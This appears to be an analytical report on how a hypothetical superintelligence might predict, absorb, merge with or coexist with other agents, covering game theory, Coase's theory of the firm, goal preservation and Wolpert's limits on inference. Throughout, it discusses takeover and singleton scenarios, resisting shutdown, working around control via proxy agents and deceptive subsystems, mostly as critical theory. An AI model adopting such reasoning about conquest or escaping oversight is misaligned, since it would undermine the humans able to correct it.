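# External agents that a superintelligence cannot internalise or fully model

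## What an external agent is, and how it differs from other uncertainty

A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. It might share the world with other agents that have aims of their own, such as human governments, an AI trained by a rival company, copies of itself on distant spacecraft, and perhaps alien civilisations or the builders of a simulation in which it unknowingly runs. How far could a superintelligence absorb or predict these agents, and how might it act towards those it can neither absorb nor predict?

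No superintelligence exists. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, define one as a system that, in virtually every field, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. They regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match even a median person in all areas. Elon Musk announced on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, but he named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026); the computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car yet drives itself in all conditions. The exchange arose from an Anthropic researcher's claim to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI Claude. Raj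 (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, describes the proof as still under scrutiny, and even a correct proof would show superhuman ability in only one domain. Some experts expect superintelligence as early as 2027, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Until one exists, claims about how a superintelligence would deal with other agents have to rest on theorems, game theory, cosmology and argument, supplemented by experiments on weaker systems.

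### Agents and boundaries

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent, unlike a mere force, is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock blocking a pipe, by contrast, would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

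In one worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and to the left with probability 0.1, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. The mouse counts as an agent because it would go left if the odds on the cheese were reversed and it knew about the change. A hurricane does not adapt in this way, since it would follow the same track even if flooding the city harmed no one. An enemy who floods the city to win a war would try something else if the flood did no harm.

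By this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it does not adapt when someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI systems the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen program it produces. A superintelligence could learn such a program's behaviour much as it learns the weather, until the people who maintain the program notice and retrain it.

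An *external agent* is a goal-directed system whose choices are not made by the superintelligence's own decision procedure. An agent's *boundary* separates what its own decision procedure settles from everything else, and it need not match the physical edges of any machine. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances running in parallel, and these all lie inside the boundary if one procedure settles what they do. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) study *embedded agents*, which are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it, and warn that such an agent may create subsystems, on purpose or by accident, that pursue goals of their own. A subsystem whose only goal is to make money may therefore be an external agent even if it runs on the superintelligence's own hardware.

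A superintelligence *internalises* an agent outside its boundary by bringing it inside through control, merger or replacement, so that the agent no longer pursues separate aims. A superintelligence may well have an incentive to do this. It *fully models* the agent if it can correctly predict what the agent would do in response to every action the superintelligence might take. This requires far more than a good record of forecasts. A diplomat may correctly predict that a neighbouring state will keep the peace this year but have no idea how it would respond to a blockade, and the decision whether to impose one depends on that response.

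A system that had internalised every rival within reach would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. So even a singleton can have external agents, both under its authority and beyond its reach, but none that can challenge its supremacy.

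### Prediction, control and insurance

An agent can do three things about a variable outside its boundary: predict it, control it, or insure against it. A farmer who fears drought can check a forecast, dig an irrigation channel, or buy crop insurance. These measures partly replace one another, so a farmer with a good channel needs the forecast less.

Each measure gets harder when the variable is another agent's choice. An irrigation channel changes how a drought affects the crop, but an opponent might look for a way around such a defence. A merchant who insures himself by keeping half his grain in a second valley is well protected against floods, because where he stores the grain does not affect where floods happen. An enemy who learns of the arrangement, however, may burn both warehouses. A forecast does not change the storm, but a rival may act on what it expects the forecaster to predict.

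Nature is also hard to predict. In 1814 the mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position at one instant and could calculate the whole future from them. *Chaos* prevents any real approximation to it, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast with initial error *e* stays useful for *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days, where *E* is the largest tolerable error. If they double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days. Detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, and because quantum physics limits how small the initial error can be, no amount of intelligence can extend that horizon indefinitely. Noise is a simpler limit, since nobody without access to the mechanism can predict the next toss of a fair coin, however many earlier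 tosses they have on record. These limits are part of what Genewein and colleagues mean when they call a superintelligence neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

Yet efforts to predict chaotic or noisy systems can make lasting progress. Better instruments extend forecasts, if only slightly. More data reveal how often floods occur in the long run, which is all an insurer needs, even when no one can predict the date of the next flood. In some chaotic systems, the statistics change over time, so even these frequencies become unreliable. Most importantly, the atmosphere does not change its behaviour because someone has learned to predict it.

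### Matching pennies

The children's game *matching pennies* shows what changes when the variable is a rival. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails, at the same moment. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ. The loser gets nothing.

Suppose first that the matcher plays against a machine that tosses a biased coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. After a thousand rounds, the matcher knows the bias to within a few percentage points, shows heads every time, and wins 60 per cent of the rounds for as long as the game lasts. More data improves the estimate and doesn't make the matcher play worse.

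If a rival replaces the machine, with the same payoffs and the same record of 60 per cent heads, the matcher draws the same conclusion and switches to heads. The rival expects this, or notices it after a few losses, and shows tails. The matcher's forecast was accurate when made, but acting on it made it false. If the matcher expects the rival's change and moves to tails as well, heads becomes the rival's best choice again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player always gains by changing.

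Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability *p* and the mismatcher with probability *q*. The coins match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). A mismatcher who knows *p* will always show the side that the matcher shows less often, so the matcher's chance of winning is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. For example, a matcher who shows heads 60 per cent of the time can expect to win only 40 per cent of the rounds against such a rival. This chance is largest at *p* = ½, where the matcher can expect to win half the rounds whatever the rival does. Showing each side half the time is not enough, however, because a player who strictly alternates between heads and tails will lose every round once the rival spots the pattern.

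A fair coin, tossed in private, is therefore a complete defence in this game. A superintelligence with unlimited data and computing power would win half its rounds against a child with such a coin, unless it could see the coin or tamper with it. Randomness protects a player completely only where the choices are symmetrical and neither player has a better move to find. In chess, where some moves are better than others, a child who chose moves by coin toss would lose to any competent player.

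The game shows why extra data and computing power help in predicting a storm but may not help in predicting a rival. Learning a rival's habit is useful only while the habit lasts, and the rival has a reason to drop any habit that loses it points. If the rival is much weaker, it may not notice its own habits, and the stronger player can exploit them. If the two are comparable, whatever improves one player's forecasts is likely to improve the other's, so neither necessarily gains an advantage.

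*Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, gives a starker version. Someone has to map a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and intend to build the road differently, so no map that shows a definite route can be accurate, however skilled the mapmaker. It would take a proof to establish whether anything like this holds for predictors in general.

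*Strategic uncertainty* is uncertainty about a choice that depends on what the chooser expects you to do. It can remain even when you know all the rules and payoffs. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) points out that talking does not remove it either, because the players cannot verify each other's true intentions. Strategic uncertainty also differs from uncertainty about what follows once everyone has acted. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) makes this distinction in games that resemble climate policy, where a country may be unsure how much the others will cut their emissions and, separately, how much damage a given total of emissions will do. Better climate science reduces the uncertainty about damage without revealing what the other governments will decide.

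Strategic uncertainty can arise even between agents who are not hostile to each other. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass on opposite sides, and each would be willing to announce a choice in advance. They can still collide, because each has to guess what the other will guess. Unlike in matching pennies, both players gain from being predictable, so a convention such as keeping left can remove the uncertainty.

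### Kinds of external agent

How much of a problem an external agent poses depends on whether the superintelligence can observe, reach or overpower it, which varies a good deal between agents.

| Kind of agent | Observe? | Reach? | Overpower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and their institutions | Yes, apart from private intentions | Yes | Perhaps; it depends how much power intelligence brings |
| Rival AIs | In part; a rival can conceal its code and plans | Yes, on the same planet | Doubtful if the two are comparable |
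| Distant copies and successors | With a delay that grows with distance | Yes, but slowly | A copy starts as an equal; a successor may be stronger |
| Alien civilisations within range | Astronomers have found none so far | Only across interstellar distances | Unknown |
| Simulators, if there are any | Only if they choose to show themselves | Only through what they choose to watch | No; they run the hardware |
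| Civilisations beyond any contact | No | No | No, and they cannot attack either |

Only humans and their institutions exist today in the form described in the table. Rival AIs and copies would require stronger versions of systems that people already build, but no new kind of science. Aliens are a conjecture, and simulators are a philosophical hypothesis.

The common assumption that a superintelligence could overpower humanity deserves some suspicion. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary, explains that in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an AI has a "superpower" in hacking, strategy or persuasion only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Under this definition, two equally capable superintelligences in one civilisation would both lack superpowers, because neither would exceed the combined abilities of a world that contains the other.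 The summary also cites the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that large gains in intelligence need not bring large gains in power, since an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

A superintelligence knows the design of its copies exactly, but not what has happened to them since they were made. A signal to Mars takes between three and twenty-two minutes, and one to the nearest star more than four years, so a distant copy must act on experiences that the original has not had. The boundary between copies can also be unclear. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, one of them might think that it controls the actions of both or only its own, depending on how it draws the line around itself. A superintelligence that builds a successor holds all the power at the start, because it decides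 what to build, but a successor that is more intelligent may later use that intelligence against its maker.

A superintelligence cannot use observation to predict what simulators or civilisations beyond contact will do. It can only reason generally about what such agents would probably want. Simulators matter far more in practice, because a simulator could switch off the world that the superintelligence inhabits, while a civilisation whose signals can never arrive cannot physically harm it.

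### Danger to the system and danger to people

An external agent can threaten the superintelligence's aims, the people who live under the superintelligence or depend on it, or both. A threat to one is often not a threat to the other. People who lived under a cruel superintelligence, for example, might have good reason to hope for a rival. Bostrom lists what limits the damage when an ordinary state goes bad: other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. None of these protections would operate under a bad singleton, so "all the eggs are in one basket". He adds that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce the hazard.

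The superintelligence may also be able to survive disasters that would kill the people. Digital systems can store exact copies of themselves, including their memories, and restart from them. A system with copies around several stars could rationally risk a war that destroyed one planet if its aims gave little weight to the inhabitants, who would have no copies. Peace would not guarantee their safety either, because two superintelligences might reach a settlement that suits both but hands over the territory where those people live.

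## Absorbing other agents, and why some stay outside

A superintelligence that brought every other agent inside its boundary would have no rivals left to predict. Whether it could do this depends on the resources needed to move the boundary and on whether the agents it absorbs remain inside.

### Where the boundary lies

A *Markov blanket* is a statistical boundary that can be defined without mentioning goals. It is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. If *I*, *E* and *B* are the states of the inside, the outside and the blanket, the condition is P(*I*, *E* | *B*) = P(*I* | *B*) × P(*E* | *B*). Suppose a clerk works in a sealed room and deals with the world only through a letterbox. The clerk's ledger varies with the price of wheat in town, because merchants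 post their orders through the box. But someone who had read every letter that went in or out would learn nothing more about the ledger by visiting the market.

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, used this idea in 2022 to describe the boundaries between agents. He divides the world into an agent's interior, its environment, and a boundary with a passive part, through which the environment affects the interior, and an active part, through which the interior affects the environment. The clerk's incoming letters belong to the passive part and the outgoing letters to the active part. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much the environment at one moment reveals about the interior at the next, beyond what the boundary and the earlier interior already reveal, and does the same in the other direction. The inward leak would be large if someone whispered prices through a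 hole in the wall, and the outward leak would be large if a visitor photographed the ledger and sold the pictures. A superintelligence that makes another agent an offer acts through the passive part of that agent's boundary, but one that rewrites the agent's memory bypasses the boundary.

One objection is that the modeller draws these boundaries, since whether a set of variables forms a blanket depends on which variables the model contains. A model of the town could just as well treat the whole trading house, with its hundred clerks, as a single unit. *AGIs as collectives* makes a similar point about scale. Chimpanzees were in trouble because millions of humans became far more intelligent as a group through cultural evolution, not because one human was clever enough to take over the world. A set of cooperating AIs might likewise be best thought of as one AI. A stone has a Markov blanket too,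 so distinguishing agents from other objects also requires something like Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation.

The objection is right that statistics alone does not settle where an agent ends. But if the boundary is meant to show who decides what, the modeller cannot draw it just anywhere. A general may count an allied army among his own forces, but the army will still go home if its commander decides to leave. A superintelligence will make the same mistake if it counts an agent that still makes its own decisions as part of itself.

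### Control, replacement and merger

A superintelligence could try to *control* another agent by threatening it, locking it up or holding its off switch. None of this internalises the agent, which keeps its own aims and will act on them when control fails. Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that if designers tried to stop an AI system from altering its own code, the system would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building proxy agents to do the forbidden work. This is a reason to expect control to fail when the controlled agent is a capable AI. Control internalises an agent only if it extends to the agent's aims, as it would if the superintelligence could rewrite another AI's goals and check the result.

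In *replacement*, the superintelligence destroys the agent and puts a copy of itself, or a simple machine, in its place. This eliminates the agent's separate aims, but also any knowledge that only the agent had. For example, a conqueror who kills the only engineers who understand the waterworks prevents them from rebelling, but may be unable to keep the water running.

*Merger* preserves more of each agent's goals. *Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) describes two AIs that jointly build a third, which tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how much an agent wants it. The original AIs then transfer all their information and assets to the new one. Each has to verify the new system's aims only once, during construction. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, since it could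 have something to hide.

In practice, the two parties could agree on a design, build it where both can watch, and hand over their assets in small steps, so that a party who cheats at any step gains little. The last step is awkward because both originals have to shut down and neither wants to go first. They also have to agree on the weights, which is a separate bargaining problem.

The weighted average can also give one party nothing. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and the merged system has 1,000 tonnes of steel. If every tonne is worth the same to its user and the paperclip side has a weight of 0.6, the merged system maximises the average by turning all the steel into paperclips, and the staple side gets nothing despite its weight of 0.4. If each extra tonne is instead worth less than the last, with utility growing as the logarithm of the steel, the system maximises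 0.6 × log(*x*) + 0.4 × log(1,000 − *x*), where *x* is the tonnes used for paperclips. It then uses 600 tonnes for paperclips and 400 for staples. Merger therefore suits agents that value each extra tonne less than the last, while others might prefer to divide the steel and stay separate, or to draw lots for who gets the larger weight.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* raises the more basic doubt that future AIs may not have explicit utility functions. If they don't, the claim that they could combine them is little better supported than the same claim about humans. The post also compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. This is a strong objection to the idea that anything like today's neural networks could merge, because their aims, if they have any, are stored in billions of numbers that nobody can yet reliably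 interpret. The objection is weaker for superintelligences, which might rebuild themselves in a form that is easier to read so that they could merge, although nobody has shown that they could do this without changing their aims.

Human control might also prevent some agents from merging. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considers an AI that lets humans shut down or alter it and its successors. It seemingly could not merge with an AI that gives humans no such power, because the merged system would either obey a shutdown order or not. An AI under human control may therefore have to stay out of other AIs' mergers and compete with the merged systems.

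### When absorbing beats contracting

Even agents that can merge may do better to trade. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy whatever they need on the market. He answered that using the market has costs, since a buyer has to discover prices, negotiate and draw up contracts. A firm avoids some of these costs by giving orders instead, but this gets harder to manage as the firm grows. It therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

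Suppose a baker loses 10 a month to haggling with a miller, checking the flour and waiting for late deliveries. If she bought the mill, she would save the 10 but pay 6 for extra administration and lose 7 because a hired miller takes less care than an owner. Owning the mill would cost 13, so she keeps buying flour. If she could put a perfect copy of herself in charge of the mill, who wanted the bakery to prosper as much as she does, the loss of 7 would vanish. Owning the mill would then cost 6, and she would buy it.

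Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Many industries reward size, because a large firm spreads its fixed costs over more sales. But human firms stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might quarrel or mislead each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Dai attributes much of this cost to differences in values, which lead people to hide information, monitor one another and spend resources on displays of good faith. A firm whose workers were all AGIs loyal to one chief executive would avoid almost all of that cost. Dai sees no reason, judging by output alone, not to let copies of one AGI control everything, and suggests that some countries might put their whole economies under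 a single AGI to outcompete the rest.

This argument relies on an analogy with firms, and it overlooks two problems. First, copies with identical values still have to transmit and process information, so a central office can be too slow or too ill-informed to run a distant branch well, even when everyone in the branch is loyal. Second, economies of scale do not explain how one owner gains control of the whole world. If several countries had AGIs of similar quality, each could unify its own economy, and the result would be a few enormous agents that had not been merged by contract or purchase.

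Dai's earlier post describes a different process that may stop at a similar point. Minds that cannot merge directly might agree to modify themselves to pursue one combined utility function, with a trusted third party checking that they have all done so. Each such pact leaves fewer separate groups. When only two are left, no third party remains to check them, so the process may stop just short of a singleton.

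### The argument for absorbing every other agent

One can argue that a superintelligence would try to absorb everyone, whatever it wanted, as follows:

1. Outsiders can obstruct almost any goal.
2. Greater capability makes it feasible to absorb them.
3. Absorbing them removes the uncertainty about what they will do.

Support for the claim about obstruction comes mainly from work on *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve other goals. Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, and acquire resources. His example in the later talk was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so a sufficiently powerful one would resist being switched off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources. Omohundro calls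 these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a more careful version. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns without any such urge, because not filing would get in the way of almost everything else they want to do. He concludes that even a superintelligence that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, eliminate potential threats.

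None of this requires malice, and the reasoning is plausible. But it is only an argument about what would help, all else equal, and it depends heavily on the qualifications "in many situations" and "if possible".

#### Easily satisfied goals

A system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips needs very little steel, but Bostrom argues that it could still have a reason for conquest. It could never be quite certain that it had made 32 good paperclips, so it could always use more resources to check again. This argument works if checking has no downside and the system has nothing better to do. But suppose that, after its first check, the system estimates a one-in-a-million chance that it miscounted. Further checking could then raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. If seizing the world's resources carried even a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone would destroy the system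 and its paperclips, the system would do better not to seize them.

Bostrom gives the better example of a superintelligence that cares only about one small region of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from elsewhere, which it could use to defend the planet and to build computers that work out how best to use it. As technology matures, extra resources become so easy to obtain that even a small benefit justifies collecting them. Modest goals therefore do not guarantee restraint, but they do make a system less willing to run risks for small gains. Goals with a near deadline have a similar effect. A system that wanted other agents to remain free would defeat its own purpose by absorbing them.

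#### The cost of conquest

Suppose an outsider, if left alone, will cause a loss *L* with probability *h*. An attempt to absorb it uses resources worth *C* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a failed attempt brings a loss *F* from retaliation. If removing the danger is the only motive, the attempt is worthwhile only when *hL* > *C* + (1 − *s*)*F*. For example, if the outsider has a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100, the expected loss from leaving it alone is 5. If an attempt uses resources worth 2, succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise brings a loss of 50, its expected loss is 2 + 5 = 7, so the superintelligence should leave the outsider alone. If the chance of success rises to 98 per cent, the expected loss from an attempt falls to 2 + 1 = 3, and the attempt becomes worthwhile.

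Greater capability reduces the resources absorption takes and makes it more reliable, as the argument assumes, but it also makes outsiders less dangerous, so it does not always favour absorption. If the superintelligence's defences improve until the outsider has only a 1 per cent chance of doing the damage, the expected loss is 1, and an attempt that uses resources worth 3 is again a waste. Weak outsiders are not necessarily safe, however, because they occupy land and contain matter that a superintelligence might want for other purposes, and it could take both whatever the outsiders were likely to do.

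#### Rivals of equal power

The claim that greater capability makes absorption feasible applies only when the superintelligence is more capable than its target. An attempt to absorb an equal may have no better than an even chance of success, and failure may mean losing everything. Bostrom restricts his account of unlimited expansion to a singleton, which has no significant rivals. He says that a superintelligence unsure whether other powerful superintelligences exist would face strategic complications that "we do not currently fully comprehend", and that these may qualify his examples of convergent goals.

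Rivals can also combine against a superintelligence. The second to tenth strongest powers in a system may together be far stronger than the first, although real states rarely form alliances that broad. A superintelligence that starts absorbing its neighbours gives the remaining powers a reason to form one. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom warns of the harms and risks of creating a singleton by force where opposing powers are strong.

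#### What absorption leaves uncertain

Absorbing a rival replaces uncertainty about the rival with uncertainty about whatever results. A merged successor has aims that its makers chose and checked, so they know far more about it than about a stranger. But if it is smarter than they were, they will not know how it will pursue those aims. As Bostrom observes, you can know that an agent will seek resources without knowing what it will do to get them.

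A large system also has to divide its work among subsystems, any of which may become an external agent. Demski and Garrabrant note that even a search through a rich enough space of programs can turn up such an agent, and that the agent has an incentive to appear to share the larger system's aims. A superintelligence that has absorbed ten rivals, and set millions of subordinate programs to work on what it took from them, may have replaced ten visible opponents with hidden ones. It would at least be better equipped to deal with these, since it can inspect and stop programs on its own hardware.

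#### A singleton without conquest

A single power might also arise without a superintelligence conquering the rest. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He adds that only a singleton may be able to solve some problems, such as arms races, and that support for creating one could grow as these worsen. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would help it form, while cryptography might hinder it. Once formed, it might be permanently stable.

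The trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up, so political units do not always get larger. The argument also stretches the idea of a single agency. Bostrom allows that a singleton could arise if all advanced cultures shared the same basic values, even without a common government. Such a world might have no serious conflicts, but each culture would still have to guess what the others would do.

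### Distance within one civilisation

The argument for absorption is weakest over long distances, because no amount of intelligence can make a signal travel faster than light. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. If an instance of a superintelligence at one edge asked an instance at the other edge a question, the answer would arrive about 200,000 years later. Distant parts of a civilisation that size would have to make almost all their own decisions, however loyal they were and however much the centre knew.

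The faster a system thinks, the shorter the distance at which delay becomes a problem. A message takes about a fifth of a second to go halfway around the Earth by optical fibre and back. To a system that thinks a million times faster than a person, that would be like waiting more than two days for a reply. An exchange with the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, which would be like a month. People have run large organisations under delays like these, but not always with good control. In the eighteenth century, letters between London and Calcutta took around six months each way, and the East India Company's governors fought wars that its directors had not approved.

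A fleet can travel no faster than a message. Suppose a colony 50,000 light-years from the centre rebels. The centre learns of this 50,000 years later, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light needs another 100,000 years to arrive. By then the rebels have had 150,000 years to prepare, and the fleet is following a plan based on the colony as it was when the rebellion began.

The centre could instead prevent rebellion by sending a trusted copy of itself with every colony ship. Bostrom expects a superintelligent singleton to spread through self-replicating probes in a sphere that grows at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything further out of reach. The same expansion would eventually separate colonies in distant galaxy clusters permanently. A civilisation on that scale stays unified only if its copies keep the same aims without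 supervision, so the limits on absorption by force make reliable copying far more important.

### When a copy becomes an external agent

Bostrom suggests that final goals may distinguish digital minds better than bodies, memories or abilities do. Software can change hardware and share memories freely, so an agent has most reason to preserve its goals. On this view, a galaxy full of copies with the same goals is in some sense one agent. This report uses a stricter boundary, which also requires that the same decision procedure determine what the copies do.

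A copy becomes external when its procedure changes so much that the original's procedure no longer determines its choices, not merely when it is far away. This can happen because the copy learns, redesigns itself, or suffers damage that changes its aims. If it has only improved its methods, it is external but still friendly, whereas a copy whose aims have changed may be a dangerous rival because it knows the original's design.

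Some goals put copies in conflict from the moment of copying. If Omohundro's chess robot wants *itself* to win as many games as possible, then two exact copies want different things, because "itself" refers to a different robot in each. If they play each other, at least one will fail to win. A robot that wanted good chess to be played somewhere in the world would have no such conflict with its copies.

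#### Preserving goals by copying

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that goals need not drift, because AGI would make it possible to store a wide range of complex values digitally, and error correction could preserve them accurately for millions of years, perhaps far longer. *Weak point in most important century lock in* likewise argues that a largely digital society could stay stable for billions of years, because its rulers could keep several copies of anything important and use them to reverse any change.

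Suppose a system stores each bit of its goals in eleven places and resets them all to the majority value every day, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on a given day. The majority is wrong only if at least six of the eleven copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 462 × (10⁻⁶)⁶, or roughly 5 × 10⁻³⁴. Even for a file of a trillion bits, the chance that any bit changes permanently over a billion years is less than one in a billion.

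This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A war that destroys all eleven sites, or an intruder who alters six of them on the same day, invalidates it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that institutions could be very stable, but they make exceptions for worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action. Spreading the copies over many planets reduces the danger from catastrophes. Intelligent action is harder to rule out, because it includes attacks by external agents that the superintelligence has failed to absorb and deliberate choices by its own copies.

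A more serious difficulty is that an agent's goals may not be stored separately from the rest of it. In a trained neural network, whatever plays the role of goals is spread through the same numbers that hold its knowledge and skills. Freezing these numbers preserves the goals but stops the network from learning, while letting it learn may change the goals. A civilisation could keep a frozen copy of its original self and restart it from time to time to judge its descendants. But after a million years of further learning, the descendants might be able to mislead the copy.

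Mathematical proof does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose a system wants to prove that its successor, which reasons from the same axioms, will never prove anything false. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every P could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that a successor as powerful as itself is generally reliable. Demski and Garrabrant count this *Löbian obstacle* among the open problems of delegation. The obstacle rules out one kind of certainty but not all grounds for confidence, since an engineer can trust a bridge without a formal proof that it is safe.

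#### Deliberate changes

Even a copy that perfectly understands its goals may decide to change them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that changes its utility function to value revenge, even to its own detriment, and shows this to a possible attacker to deter it. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping promises a final goal so that others will trade with it, or delete parts of its utility function that take more resources to store than they are likely to be worth. A colony with hostile neighbours might therefore come to value revenge while a peaceful colony does not, and the two might delete different parts of their utility functions.

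Error correction would reverse these changes and so defeat their purpose. A neighbour who knows that the colony restores its old goals every night has little reason to fear its new desire for revenge. A civilisation may therefore be unable to keep its copies from changing and still have them deal effectively with strangers.

Bostrom mentions that an agent may have to translate its goals into new terms if its basic picture of the world changes. For example, if a system's goal refers to "people" and it later learns to make minds that split and merge, it has to decide what counts as a person. Two distant copies of the system could start out identical and decide this differently.

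#### The same goals with different information

Even if two copies keep exactly the same goals and way of reasoning, they will make different decisions when they hold different information, just as a program gives different outputs for different inputs. They may also fail to coordinate, despite their shared goals.

Two copies of a superintelligence might be at stars ten light-years apart, with a failing settlement between them that one ship could save. The rescue is worth 10 to both copies, and each ship sent subtracts 4. Each copy's ship works with probability 0.9, but neither copy can learn in time whether the other's ship works. If each sends its ship whenever it works, they save the settlement 99 per cent of the time but usually send a ship that isn't needed, for an average gain of 9.9 − 7.2 = 2.7. They do better if they agree before parting that only the first copy will send its ship,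 which gives an average gain of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If they could tell each other in time whether their ships worked, the second copy would send its ship only when the first copy's had failed, and the average gain would be 0.99 × 6 = 5.94.

The missing 0.54 comes from the distance between two copies that agree about everything. They do not have to outguess each other as rivals do, and they can settle in advance on the best rule for acting apart. Even that rule cannot recover the loss, because the second copy cannot know when it should step in.

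## Why two predictors cannot both predict each other

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert proved that two independent agents cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly. Some ignorance would therefore remain between them even if signals were instantaneous and computing power were unlimited.

### Inference devices

Wolpert noticed that observing, predicting, remembering and controlling share a simple structure, though they seem to need very different equipment. A forecaster who can predict the sky at noon, someone who watches it at noon, and someone who remembers it the next day must all be able to consider whether the sky is cloudy at noon and correctly answer yes or no.

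An *inference device* is anything with this structure, described by two functions on *U*, the set of all possible histories of the universe. Each history covers the whole of time and obeys the laws of physics. For a history *u*, the *setup function* *X*(*u*) gives the device's starting arrangement, including the question it faces and any data or program it has. The *conclusion function* *Y*(*u*) gives its final answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history, so a machine that can only answer yes does not count.

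The device *weakly infers* a variable Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup *x* such that in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*, the answer is yes exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ. If Γ is the state of the sky at noon, one setup has to guarantee the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another the right answer to "Will it be clear?" The device fails if, in even one possible history, it has the first setup and answers no but the sky is cloudy at noon.

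This standard allows no errors but requires little else. Wolpert (2017) points out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that a device gets credit even when it is right by accident. Suppose a broken barometer always answers no at one setting, and that setting can occur only in histories where the sky turns out clear. At that setting, the barometer correctly answers "Will it be cloudy?" without measuring anything. A proof that no device can meet this standard therefore also rules out every stricter kind of infallible prediction.

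### Questions that defeat a device

No device can infer everything. Suppose a computer has to answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer is not no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. The computer therefore cannot infer its own conclusion.

Because the computer is part of the world, the same question can be asked about physics. Suppose the universe is deterministic and no two histories ever merge. Some of the states it could be in at 11 o'clock are ones in which the computer's answer is yes, and these lead to a certain set of states at noon. Before 11 o'clock, someone asks the computer whether the universe at noon will be outside that set. The question has a definite answer, and the computer is certain to get it wrong. In this limited sense, Laplace's intellect could not exist inside the universe it was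 supposed to predict, even if that universe were deterministic.

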